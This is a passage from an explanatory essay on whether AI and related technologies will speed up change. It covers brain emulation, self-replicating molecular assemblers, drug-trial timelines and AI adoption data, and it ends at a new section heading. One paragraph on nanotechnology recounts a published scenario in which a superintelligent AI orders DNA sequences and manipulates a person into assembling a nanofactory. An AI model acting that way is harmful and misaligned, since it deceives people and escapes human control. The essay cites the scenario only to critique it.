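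A connectome leaves out much of what an emulation needs. Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that it gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delay or the electrical properties of the neurons on either side. Those depend on chemistry that electron microscopes barely show. Brains also use hundreds of signalling chemicals that change how circuits behave, and most models ignore them. A scan captures one moment, while synapses in a living brain keep changing as the animal learns. An emulated scientist whose synapses never changed might remember her training but could not learn from new experiments.

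Researchers can fill some of these gaps by recording a living brain and adjusting the model until it responds the same way. But nobody has simultaneously recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at single-cell resolution. Most recordings last minutes to hours, and the most common method tracks calcium, which changes too slowly to reveal every spike.

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows the importance of the information that a wiring diagram leaves out. Researchers published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, but forty years later the best models reproduce only a few basic behaviours.

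The table puts the animals on one scale. The coverage figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Brain | Neurons | Size relative to the fly's | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | 0.002 | Complete, in about ten animals | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | 0.7 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80% |
| Adult fruit fly | About 139,000 | 1 | Complete | Tens of thousands |
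| Mouse | About 70 million | 500 | 0.2% | About 1% |
| Human | About 86 billion | 600,000 | Less than a millionth | Tiny samples |

The mouse's 0.2% is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, whose map the MICrONS project published in 2025. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, although people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Before the scan, researchers recorded about 75,000 of them while the mouse watched films. A companion study trained a neural network on recordings like these to predict how neurons would respond to new kinds of image. The network is a simulation in the sense above, because its connections came from training and not from the mouse.

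### Flies in virtual bodies

FlyWire, the first complete wiring map of an adult fly's brain, appeared in 2024 after people spent 33 person-years checking an early version. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into almost the simplest model possible. They gave every neuron the same threshold, time constant and delay. They calculated the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which they found by trial and error, and made it positive if the connection excites and negative if it inhibits. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that start feeding in real flies. The model also reproduced known features of grooming circuits.

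Surprisingly, this crude model works, perhaps partly because flies' brains differ little from one another and their wiring determines much of their behavior. Learning matters far more in the mammalian cortex, as Mineault notes, so a model this simple will probably work less well for a mouse or a person.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, connected this model to a simulated body. The virtual fly walked, rubbed its front legs together and drank. Michael Andregg, the chief executive, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." According to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026), he claimed 91% behavioural accuracy, and two neuroscientists said the company's blog post had too little detail to support its claims. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* gives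 a figure of 95% for the 2024 model. That model had no body, and its published tests concerned which neurons respond, so the 95% figure doesn't measure whether the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

The demonstration also had to use something other than the mapped neurons to turn the brain's output into steps. FlyWire covers the brain but not the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which carries commands to the legs. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days after Andregg's post, was more modest and called the fly "very much a work-in-progress". The sharpest complaint came from Carboncopies, a group that wants brain emulation to succeed. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the group asked the field to agree on definitions and criteria for success, because viral posts were bypassing the usual scientific checks.

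A map that does include the nerve cord set off another round of claims in September. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* puts it at over 166,000 neurons. Within days programmers had connected it to the games Doom and Minecraft, to a robot, and to Beat Saber, in which the player slices blocks in time to music. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned one track, failed on others and made little use of its visual input. Other programmers had put a flexible, trainable controller on top of the connectome, and that controller may account for nearly all of the system's performance. An easy test is to shuffle the fly's connections at random and train the system again. If it plays just as well, the real wiring contributed nothing.

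### From a fly to a person

Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and costs roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The mouse figure agrees with a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, which Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives as $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human proofreading. To map a human brain for $10 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost per neuron about 860-fold, compared with the 165-fold cut they achieved in the past forty years.

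They may manage it faster this time, because proofreading accounts for most of the cost and software is taking it over. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest AI methods make at most a tenth as many key errors as earlier ones, which cuts the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging. So AI is already speeding up emulation research, but emulation has not yet helped AI to a comparable degree.

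Computing power is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. A simple model of a mouse brain needs one to two terabytes of memory, several times what the largest single AI chip holds, though such a chip can already do the arithmetic fast enough. With the same memory per neuron, a human brain would need 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes, or the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 chips. The largest AI data centres have far more than that. The estimate is a lower bound, because human neurons have more synapses than mouse neurons and moving signals between thousands of chips could slow the program badly. Engineers have already run simulations approaching the size of a human brain as feasibility tests, but with simplified neurons and without a complete map of human wiring.

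The overview of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* accordingly names data as the bottleneck. It says a faithful emulation of a brain with under a million neurons is increasingly plausible, potentially within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human emulation is "likely a few decades away". Both estimates come from people who work in the field. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a large increase in funding might bring the dates forward, but researchers would still have to find out which biological details a model can safely leave out.

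Researchers may never be able to record a brain's activity as completely as they can map its structure. They can take years to map a preserved brain, but they have to record a living one while it works, and physics limits how many neurons they can follow at once. To emulate a human brain, they would therefore have to infer how most of its neurons behave from structure and chemistry alone. Nobody can yet do this reliably, which is why Zanichelli and colleagues want complete data on worms, fish and flies first. If a rule correctly predicts function from structure in animals where researchers can measure both, they could then try it on larger brains.

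### Why copies of workers would speed up growth

Robin Hanson worked out the economics of emulated people, whom he calls ems, in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). Machines can be built quickly today, but raising and educating a worker takes about twenty years, and each extra machine adds less to output if the number of workers stays the same. Economists often assume that output is proportional to capital to the power 0.3 times labour to the power 0.7. On that assumption, doubling the machines alone raises output by 23%, whereas doubling both machines and workers, which factories could do if the workers were ems, doubles it.

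Suppose a computer that can run one em costs $10,000, and the em earns $20,000 a year beyond its running costs. After six months the owner can buy a second computer and copy the em onto it. The workforce would double every six months while earnings held up, but competition between copies would soon push wages down towards the cost of the hardware. Hanson expects wages to fall in this way and still expects the economy to double every month or so, because it would keep turning its output into more computers and workers.

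An economy that can manufacture all its inputs can grow exponentially with fixed technology until it runs short of energy, materials or space. The argument therefore doesn't require ems to be more intelligent than the people they were copied from, or even to invent anything. Ems would also support premise 1 if some of them did research.

The weakest part of Hanson's argument is the assumption that brain emulation will come before other AI capable of replacing workers. Any AI system that could do a worker's job would have the same effect on growth, without the need to scan a brain. If human emulation is decades away, Hanson's argument is more likely to apply to AI first. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reflects this change. It treats emulations chiefly as a possible safeguard, a way to get more trusted human thinking while other people build superintelligence,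 and discusses whether they could arrive in time to help.

### Whether the copy would be a mind

Andregg said he thought Eon's fly was conscious in a limited way. Mineault flatly denies that virtual fly brains are conscious. No accepted test could settle whether such a fly is conscious. The dispute about people is much older.

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running the right program is not enough for a mind, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. Chalmers disagrees. He imagines surgeons replacing someone's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to signals in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour would never change, including what they say about their own experience. If consciousness depended on living cells, it would have to fade or vanish without the person being able to remark on it, which Chalmers finds very implausible.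 Searle's comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a simulated calculator really does add, and a mind may be more like a calculator than a storm.

Even someone who agrees with Chalmers may doubt that the copy would be the same person as the original. Current scanning methods destroy the brain, and a method that preserved it would leave the original person alongside the copy.

Premise 1 does not depend on whether ems are conscious, because an em that solved research problems would speed up invention just as much either way. The question matters a great deal to anyone who volunteers to be scanned, and to the ems themselves if their owners can run a million of them and delete them at the end of the day.

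### Drexler's assembler

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Eric Drexler's 1986 description of his assembler, a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring in molecules, a tape of bumpy polymer carries the instructions, and the arm presses each piece into place, where a chemical reaction bonds it. Because the arm is about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, it could swing about fifty million times as often, and a million placements a second would be slow for it.

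Drexler estimated that the arms, tape reader and a simple computer would contain under 150 million atoms, and allowed a billion to be safe. Working at a million atoms a second, the device would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 doublings, which would turn one device into $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion. The weights in the table assume that the devices consist mostly of carbon.

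| Time | Doublings | Copies | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 1 | 2 | Negligible |
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
| 15 hours | 54 | 18 quadrillion | 0.4 kilograms |
| 18 hours | 66 | $7 \times 10^{19}$ | 1.5 tonnes |
| 38 hours | 138 | $3 \times 10^{41}$ | More than the Earth |

The last row is impossible. Copying stops when the materials or energy run out, and in a later design that Freitas and Merkle also reprint, the replicators depend on the special chemical bath they float in. The exact speed of copying matters less than the doubling. *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* describes a machine that takes 28 hours to copy itself, a hundred times as long as Drexler's. Sixty doublings would still produce a billion billion of these machines in 69 days.

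Bacteria prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, but not that a machine can do so quickly from simple raw materials. The computer scientist Nick Szabo points out that bacteria rely on other organisms for their ingredients, and suggests that the simplest truly self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows slowly. He suspects a general trade-off between speed and self-sufficiency. If he is right, a fast assembler would need an industry to supply its ingredients, and that industry would limit how fast it could replicate.

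### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued in 2001 that assemblers were physically impossible. He reasoned that putting an atom in a chosen place means controlling its neighbours too, which takes several tiny fingers. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because the atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

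Drexler replied in an open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the exchange that followed. Drexler's machines would bring together whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours during the reaction, so fingers don't have to hold them. Enzymes and the ribosomes that make a cell's proteins also build precise structures without fingers.

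Smalley objected that enzymes work only in water and so can't make steel, silicon crystals or anything else that water would spoil. If Drexler had some other chemistry in mind, Smalley wrote, chemists had failed to find it for centuries. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a controlled way and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules apart. He claimed that suitable reactions could run a million times a second, about as reliably as a computer switches its circuits.

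In his last letter, Smalley conceded that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but said it will usually be the wrong one. He argued that the molecules have to approach each other along a particular path through many dimensions, and that a simple arm cannot steer them along it. He expected very few reactions to work reliably this way.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley had attacked a design that Drexler did not propose. Smalley also overstated the need for water. The US National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) gives the example of the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis, which does not operate in a watery environment. But Smalley's point about the short list was good, and it could be answered only by trying the reactions.

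Congress had asked the Council to look into the matter, and the Council's committee reached much the same conclusion. It could not rule out assemblers, but it also could not predict their eventual range of reactions, error rate, speed or energy efficiency, because hardly anyone had demonstrated the key ideas in a laboratory. Researchers could model the necessary tools on a computer but could not build them, and showing that a structure would be stable does not show how to make it. The committee recommended funding researchers who could carry out experiments.

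The design requires very low error rates. If each placement fails with probability $p$, the probability that a device of $N$ atoms has no faults is about $e^{-pN}$. With a billion atoms and one failure per million placements, the average copy has a thousand faults. Even at one failure per billion placements, only about a third of the copies would be perfect. Drexler planned for redundant parts that would let a machine tolerate some faults, but nobody knows how much this relaxes the requirement.

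### What people can build now

Scanning-probe microscopes can already move single atoms with a sharp tip. The easiest experiments slide metal atoms across a metal surface, where they stay in place only at very low temperatures. Another method covers silicon with a layer of hydrogen and removes chosen hydrogen atoms, leaving a pattern that lasts at room temperature. By 2004 a team in Australia had used this method to place single phosphorus atoms in a silicon crystal. In 2016 researchers in Delft stored a kilobyte of data in the positions of chlorine atoms on copper, in an area about 100 nanometres across, at −196 °C.

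All of these are flat patterns on a prepared surface, and they are very slow to make by Drexler's standard. Even at one atom a second, a single tip would need 32 years to place a billion atoms.

DNA avoids the speed problem because trillions of structures form at once in a test tube. In 2006 Paul Rothemund showed how to fold one long strand into almost any flat shape about 100 nanometres across by adding some 200 short strands that pin it together. In 2018 a team in Munich built a DNA arm 25 nanometres long on a plate 55 nanometres wide, and used electric fields to swing it between chosen positions within milliseconds. This arm is the closest to Drexler's stubby arm, but it carries molecules from place to place and does not bond them into a product, let alone another arm.

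DNA structures also contain many errors. In 2018, Maximilian Strauss and colleagues checked individual short strands and found that the share in place ranged from 48% at the edges to 95% in the centre. A structure can keep its shape despite these errors, but a machine that needs every part to work would fail, and simple self-assembly has no way to go back and correct a mistake.

### Nanotechnology as a product of AI

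In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would be helping to end poverty and disease. Most of the 2020s have passed without an assembler. One reason is that "nanotechnology" came to refer mostly to other research. In a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler recalls that the field grew explosively after the US government began a multi-billion-dollar programme in 2001, and that this growth came partly from researchers relabelling their existing work. Very little of this work aimed to develop machines that build machines.

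People who still expect such machines now often expect AI to design them. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, a superintelligent system emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, persuades someone to mix the proteins, and so obtains a crude nanofactory that can build better ones. The two most recent accounts of how a singularity starts, Altman's of 2025 and Clark's of 2026, do not include nanotechnology as a cause. This fits the change in expectations, but two essays and a scenario are weak evidence of a general shift in opinion.

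In 2003 Drexler proposed developing molecular nanotechnology by starting with self-assembling molecules such as proteins, using them to gain a little control over chemistry, and building better tools from there. The hard part was designing molecules that fold and fit together as intended, and AI has become good at that. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for an AI system that predicts protein shapes.

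Yudkowsky's version assumes that the design works more or less the first time. Protein designers still test many candidates to find a few that work, even though they have a huge library of natural proteins to learn from. Nobody has a comparable library of reactions carried out by mechanical arms in a vacuum. An AI system could shorten Smalley's search by proposing better candidates, but it would need laboratories to test them, at least until its models of chemistry were far more accurate than today's. If it succeeded, assemblers would come after the acceleration in research, so they could not have caused it.

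## Observed speed of change in medicine and the economy

A new drug or program doesn't change anyone's life until people use it, and in the past people often took decades to benefit much from an invention. This bears on premise 3, which is that faster invention leads to faster change in bodies, economies and governance.

A long delay does not by itself refute the premise. Suppose every invention takes ten years to reach people, and the rate of invention rises tenfold in 2027. From 2037, people would experience ten times as much change each year. The premise fails if most of the extra inventions never come into use, or if the delay grows as inventions pile up because the same number of doctors, managers and builders has to deal with all of them.

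### The electric factory

In the 1980s computers were spreading through American offices, but productivity growth was disappointingly slow. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compared this with the early decades of electric power. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) put the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. By 1929, 45 years had passed since a factory first used an electric motor, according to Devine (1983), who considered the switch to electricity perhaps the most rapid and complete change of energy source in the period he studied.

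A steam-powered factory had a large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. At first, owners mostly added electric motors to this equipment, and each motor turned a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then build light, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the rest.

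For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. In the 1920s the gap was more than 5% a year, and it increased in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

The delay occurred mainly because the old factories still worked, so replacing them was unprofitable. But electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, and wages rose by 50 to 70% within a decade as mass immigration ended, which gave owners another reason to reorganise. David and Wright think the surge needed both changes. The episode therefore shows that a very useful technology can take decades to have its full effect, but it does not show that reorganising a factory takes forty years.

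### Adoption across countries

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. *How do new technologies diffuse* extends the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and reports an average of 41 years. Both averages include many poor countries, so they overstate the delay in the richest ones.

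The lag between a technology's invention and its adoption across countries has become much shorter. A study discussed in Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018) found a mean lag of 130 years for spinning machinery invented in 1779. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' levels of use have converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

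The study that Marginal Revolution discusses found that poor countries now get new technologies nearly as soon as rich ones, but that the gap in how intensively the two groups use them has widened. *How do new technologies diffuse* estimates that developing economies use new technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. AI software can reach almost any country with internet access on the day of its release, so nearly all of the remaining delay comes after people get access to it.

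### From drug candidate to treatment

Medicine has long delays for a different reason. Researchers have to find out whether a treatment is safe and works, and its effects on the human body take time to appear.

The table uses averages for 2011 to 2020 from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors*, a 2021 study by the American biotechnology industry's trade association and two partners. The first row gives a rough typical range.

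| Stage | Length | Share that pass | What faster thinking could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, laboratory and animal tests | 3–6 years | Varies widely | Most of the design, less of the testing |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, usually in a few dozen people | 2.3 years | 52% | Planning and recruitment |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit, in up to a few hundred patients | 3.6 years | 29% | Planning, recruitment and the choice of patients |
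| Phase 3: proof of benefit, often in thousands | 3.3 years | 58% | Planning, recruitment and analysis |
| Regulators' review | 1.3 years | 91% | Preparing and checking documents |

A successful drug takes 10.5 years to go from the start of phase 1 trials to approval. If the work before phase 1 takes five years and AI cuts that to one, the total falls from 15.5 years to 11.5, and even instant design would only reduce it to 10.5.

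AI could help more by choosing better candidates. Only about 8% of drugs that enter phase 1 reach approval, and phase 2 has the lowest pass rate. If better designs doubled the phase 2 pass rate, twice as many drugs would reach patients from the same number of trials. Faster invention could therefore speed up medical progress even if each drug took as long to develop as before.

How long a trial takes depends on the disease. Doctors can measure a drug's effect on blood pressure within weeks, but effects on disability, organ failure and death take much longer to measure, as Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* points out. Ageing is the extreme case, because a trial would have to follow many people for decades to show that a drug lengthens life. Investors already avoid such trials. If AI produced many more good candidate drugs while trials stayed slow, companies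 would probably develop those whose benefits they could show quickly, and treatments for ageing might benefit least.

Researchers could shorten these trials by using an early measurement that reliably predicts the later outcome. AI might find promising measurements in existing medical records, but before relying on one, researchers would need some long studies to check that it predicts what eventually happens to patients.

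### Three fast treatments

The COVID-19 vaccines show how quickly people can complete these steps when they prioritise them. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health settled their vaccine's design two days later, and American regulators authorised it on 18 December. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved only two of the 342 days between the sequence's publication and the authorisation.

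The rest of the time went into testing and manufacturing. Companies overlapped stages they usually carry out one after another, and governments paid them to build up production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Earlier research on coronaviruses and messenger RNA vaccines had solved many of the problems.

The pandemic itself also sped up the trials. Pfizer and BioNTech gave more than 43,000 volunteers either their vaccine or a placebo and waited for people to fall ill. Of the 170 cases in the final analysis, 162 were in the placebo group. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have taken about ten times as long to collect as many cases.

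The usual decade of development can therefore be shortened, which supports premise 3. But governments spent billions of dollars on a handful of vaccines during an emergency, and they could hardly do the same for hundreds of drugs at once. Distribution was also uneven. By the end of 2021, more than half of the world's population had received a dose, compared with less than a tenth of people in low-income countries.

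The second case involved a single patient, KJ Muldoon, who was born in 2024 with a rare mutation that left his liver unable to clear ammonia from his blood. The condition often kills in infancy. A team led by Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and Kiran Musunuru in Philadelphia designed a gene-editing treatment to correct his mutation, tested and manufactured it within about six months, and gave him the first of three doses in February 2025. He was then able to eat more protein and take less medicine, though nobody yet knows how long the benefit will last.

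The team could move this fast because regulators permitted the treatment for one very sick child without a comparison trial. That makes it harder to tell how much of his improvement came from the treatment. The method may be reusable for another patient with a different mutation in the liver, because only the short piece of RNA that guides the editor to its target might have to change. If regulators approve such a method as a whole, doctors could treat many rare mutations in months instead of years. Each patient would still need specialists to diagnose the mutation, make the treatment and watch for harm.

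The third case is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The company took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to having a candidate drug, which is fast. It published the results of an early phase 2 trial in 2025, more than four years after it had the candidate.

That trial had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. On average, the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose could forcefully breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 who took a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is promising, but the groups are so small that a larger trial could easily give a different result.

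Whether rentosertib is the most advanced AI-designed drug depends on what counts as AI-designed. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug from Takeda, succeeded in phase 3 trials in 2025, but its designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, and the protein it blocks was already a known target. Neither drug is evidence that AI shortens clinical trials.

### Amodei's compressed century

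The best-known forecast of faster medical progress is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has worked in biology. In October 2024 he predicted that AI would compress the progress human biologists would have made over the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10, roughly ten times the usual speed. Those 5 to 10 years start only once "powerful AI" exists, by which he meant systems smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields.

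Amodei argued that a tiny number of researchers make most of the major discoveries in biology, and that the same people often make several. This suggests that skill matters more than luck, so a large supply of skilled AI researchers should produce many more discoveries. But in a passage that Lockwood quotes in *From Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei was very sceptical that AI could deliver a hundred years of progress in one.

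Amodei wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", because researchers still have to build hardware and run experiments on living things. He expected AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. He also thought his forecast was probably close to the fastest change that society could absorb without extreme turbulence. If he is right about both the speed of change and how much change society can absorb, premise 4 would be only barely false.

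Critics disagreed with him from both sides. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that biologists would first have to run experiments much faster and collect better data. Some commenters on LessWrong thought he was too cautious, because they expected AI to become far more capable than the best humans and to use robots or nanotechnology to speed up the experiments.

Two years later, there is little sign of a tenfold acceleration in treatments that reach patients. The US Food and Drug Administration's main drug centre approved roughly 45 to 55 new drugs a year from 2023 to 2025. These approvals don't test the forecast, though, because most of the drugs came from discoveries made long before the essay, and few people would say that AI had already met Amodei's condition in those years.

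The AI-designed viruses and candidate drugs that Clark described are earlier signs, but they do not amount to a tenfold acceleration. An increase in good candidates entering trials would appear years before any increase in approvals. A higher pass rate in phase 2 would be more convincing, since a company can start more trials just by spending more.

### What businesses do with AI

Faster effects should appear first in the economy, which does not have to wait for clinical trials. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which about 18% of American firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. At that rate, six percentage points a year, half of all firms would use AI in about 2031.

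Electric motors took twenty years to go from providing 5% of the power that ran machines to providing 50%. The survey, by contrast, counts a firm as a user even if its staff only draft a few emails with AI, so it may greatly overstate how much of the firm's work has changed.

*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. That share could stay flat even if gains grew at companies that already had some, or if competition passed the benefits on to customers. But if agents were quickly transforming large companies, more of them would probably have noticed an effect on profit.

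Software is a good place to study how inventions come into use, because programmers adopted AI early and can distribute their work at almost no cost. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan described the study in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

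Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to try it. Users also have limited time, so many new apps may mostly take attention from one another. Download counts leave out some benefits, such as improvements in a program's reliability or software that a company writes only for itself. Still, the study is direct evidence that a large increase in one kind of work can produce smaller and smaller increases at each step towards use, even without clinical trials or heavy regulation.

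The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they did not find widespread displacement. Companies may be using AI for the routine tasks they used to give beginners, while experienced workers keep the tasks that need judgement.

Technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which hurt young programmers regardless of AI. An earlier version of the study tried to control for such causes by comparing workers within the same firm, and a gap remained. That answers only part of the objection, because a firm in trouble may cut its junior programmers before its other junior staff. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked surveys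 of Danish workers to official records and found almost no average effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours. Their data end before the most capable agents arrived, so both results could be right.

Revenue has grown much faster than any of these measures. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. *The Business Times* put it above $40 billion in August 2026. Axios reported a figure of nearly $70 billion in September, but relied on unnamed sources. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

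Customers are willing to pay for AI, and they may value it at far more than the price. But the August figures for the two companies total a little over $100 billion, about a third of 1% of US economic output, and many of the customers are abroad. If that total tripled every year, it would exceed US economic output within about six years. Either revenue growth will slow sharply, or the economy will grow at an unprecedented rate.

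Sales can grow fast while the share of companies reporting profits stays flat. Companies often spend money on a new technology and on retraining staff before they benefit, so measured productivity stagnates or dips before it rises. Economists call this pattern a J-curve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the present figures fit the start of such a curve, but also fit a technology that is slow to integrate. The figures would also look much the same for a while if companies were wasting their money.

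### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI can change society only as fast as people can put it to use. They accept that AI could eventually matter as much as electricity, but think its effects would come gradually even if its capabilities advanced very quickly.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* divides technological change into four steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations and laws then change to make good use of them. Each step has its own speed limit. A better model may make a better product, but it does not give a hospital a new management structure. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

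In a guide to the essay published that September, they argued that "deployment is not diffusion". ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, less than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan noted that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by 2024, but that it was used for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If generative AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity rises by less than 1%.

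These figures are old for a technology that changes this fast, and some of them reflect poor design more than reluctant users. A product change can remove a barrier in days, as when ChatGPT began to select reasoning models automatically and their use rose dramatically. But the argument does not depend on these figures. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that were not holding it back, because earlier software had already made those parts efficient.

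AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that people can use AI without waiting for their institutions. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. A hospital may take years to approve a tool that predicts infections, while its doctors consult ChatGPT on their phones. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors used AI to help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The two surveys almost certainly measured different things, and neither shows whether patients did better.

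The group's more important point is that future AI systems might solve their own deployment problems if they could learn how a company works, as a capable employee does. A company does not have to redesign itself to hire such an employee. Investors could also bypass slow companies by starting firms staffed mostly by AI that take customers from older ones, just as American manufacturers got much of the benefit of electricity by building new factories.

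This reply is good where customers care only about the price and quality of the result, as they often do with software or translation. It is weaker where somebody else has to consent or cooperate. A company with a million AI chemists would still have to recruit patients for its trials, and a company with a million AI engineers would still need land and building permits. AI Futures Project thinks superintelligence could persuade officials to cut red tape. That may be possible, but it assumes a level of ability nobody has observed, so it can't be tested with current adoption figures.

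*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk, sets out where the two sides agree. They accept that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans. They all expect early 2029 to look basically like 2025, and they agree that the world would not be normal at all if people developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could build strong AGI in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from long experience in the real world.

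Slow adoption today therefore does little to decide between them, because both sides predicted it. For the same reason, oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to treating gradual effects at the start as proof that AI will follow the path of older technologies. User numbers and benchmark scores are no more decisive, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect both to rise quickly. These measurements would be more useful:

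| What to measure | If human adopters set the pace | If AI can bypass them |
|---|---|---|
| Time from buying an AI system to using it routinely | Changes little as models improve | Falls sharply with each better model |
| Market share of new firms with very few employees | Grows over decades | Grows within a few years |
| Useful software compared with code written | Keeps lagging behind | Starts to catch up |
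| Share of working hours in which AI does the work | Rises slowly, even where AI is capable | Jumps soon after AI becomes capable |

The most direct test would be to follow similar companies as they introduce successive models for the same job, such as processing insurance claims, and record how many days of human help each model needs before it works reliably. If a model that does much better on tests still needs as many meetings, data repairs and staff training sessions, the obstacles are outside the model. If it needs far fewer, better AI is removing the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to last.

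The test should start with lightly regulated work. Where the law requires a trial or a human signature, both sides should expect delays, so a slow result would not show which of them is right. A fast result in insurance claims would be little evidence about hospitals or construction, so researchers would have to repeat the test there. Both sides said in a joint statement in November 2025 that they were working on measurements to distinguish their two futures. They have an unusual incentive to choose fair ones, since each side would have to accept the result. Narayanan and Kapoor have already conceded that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

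## Observed speed of law and government

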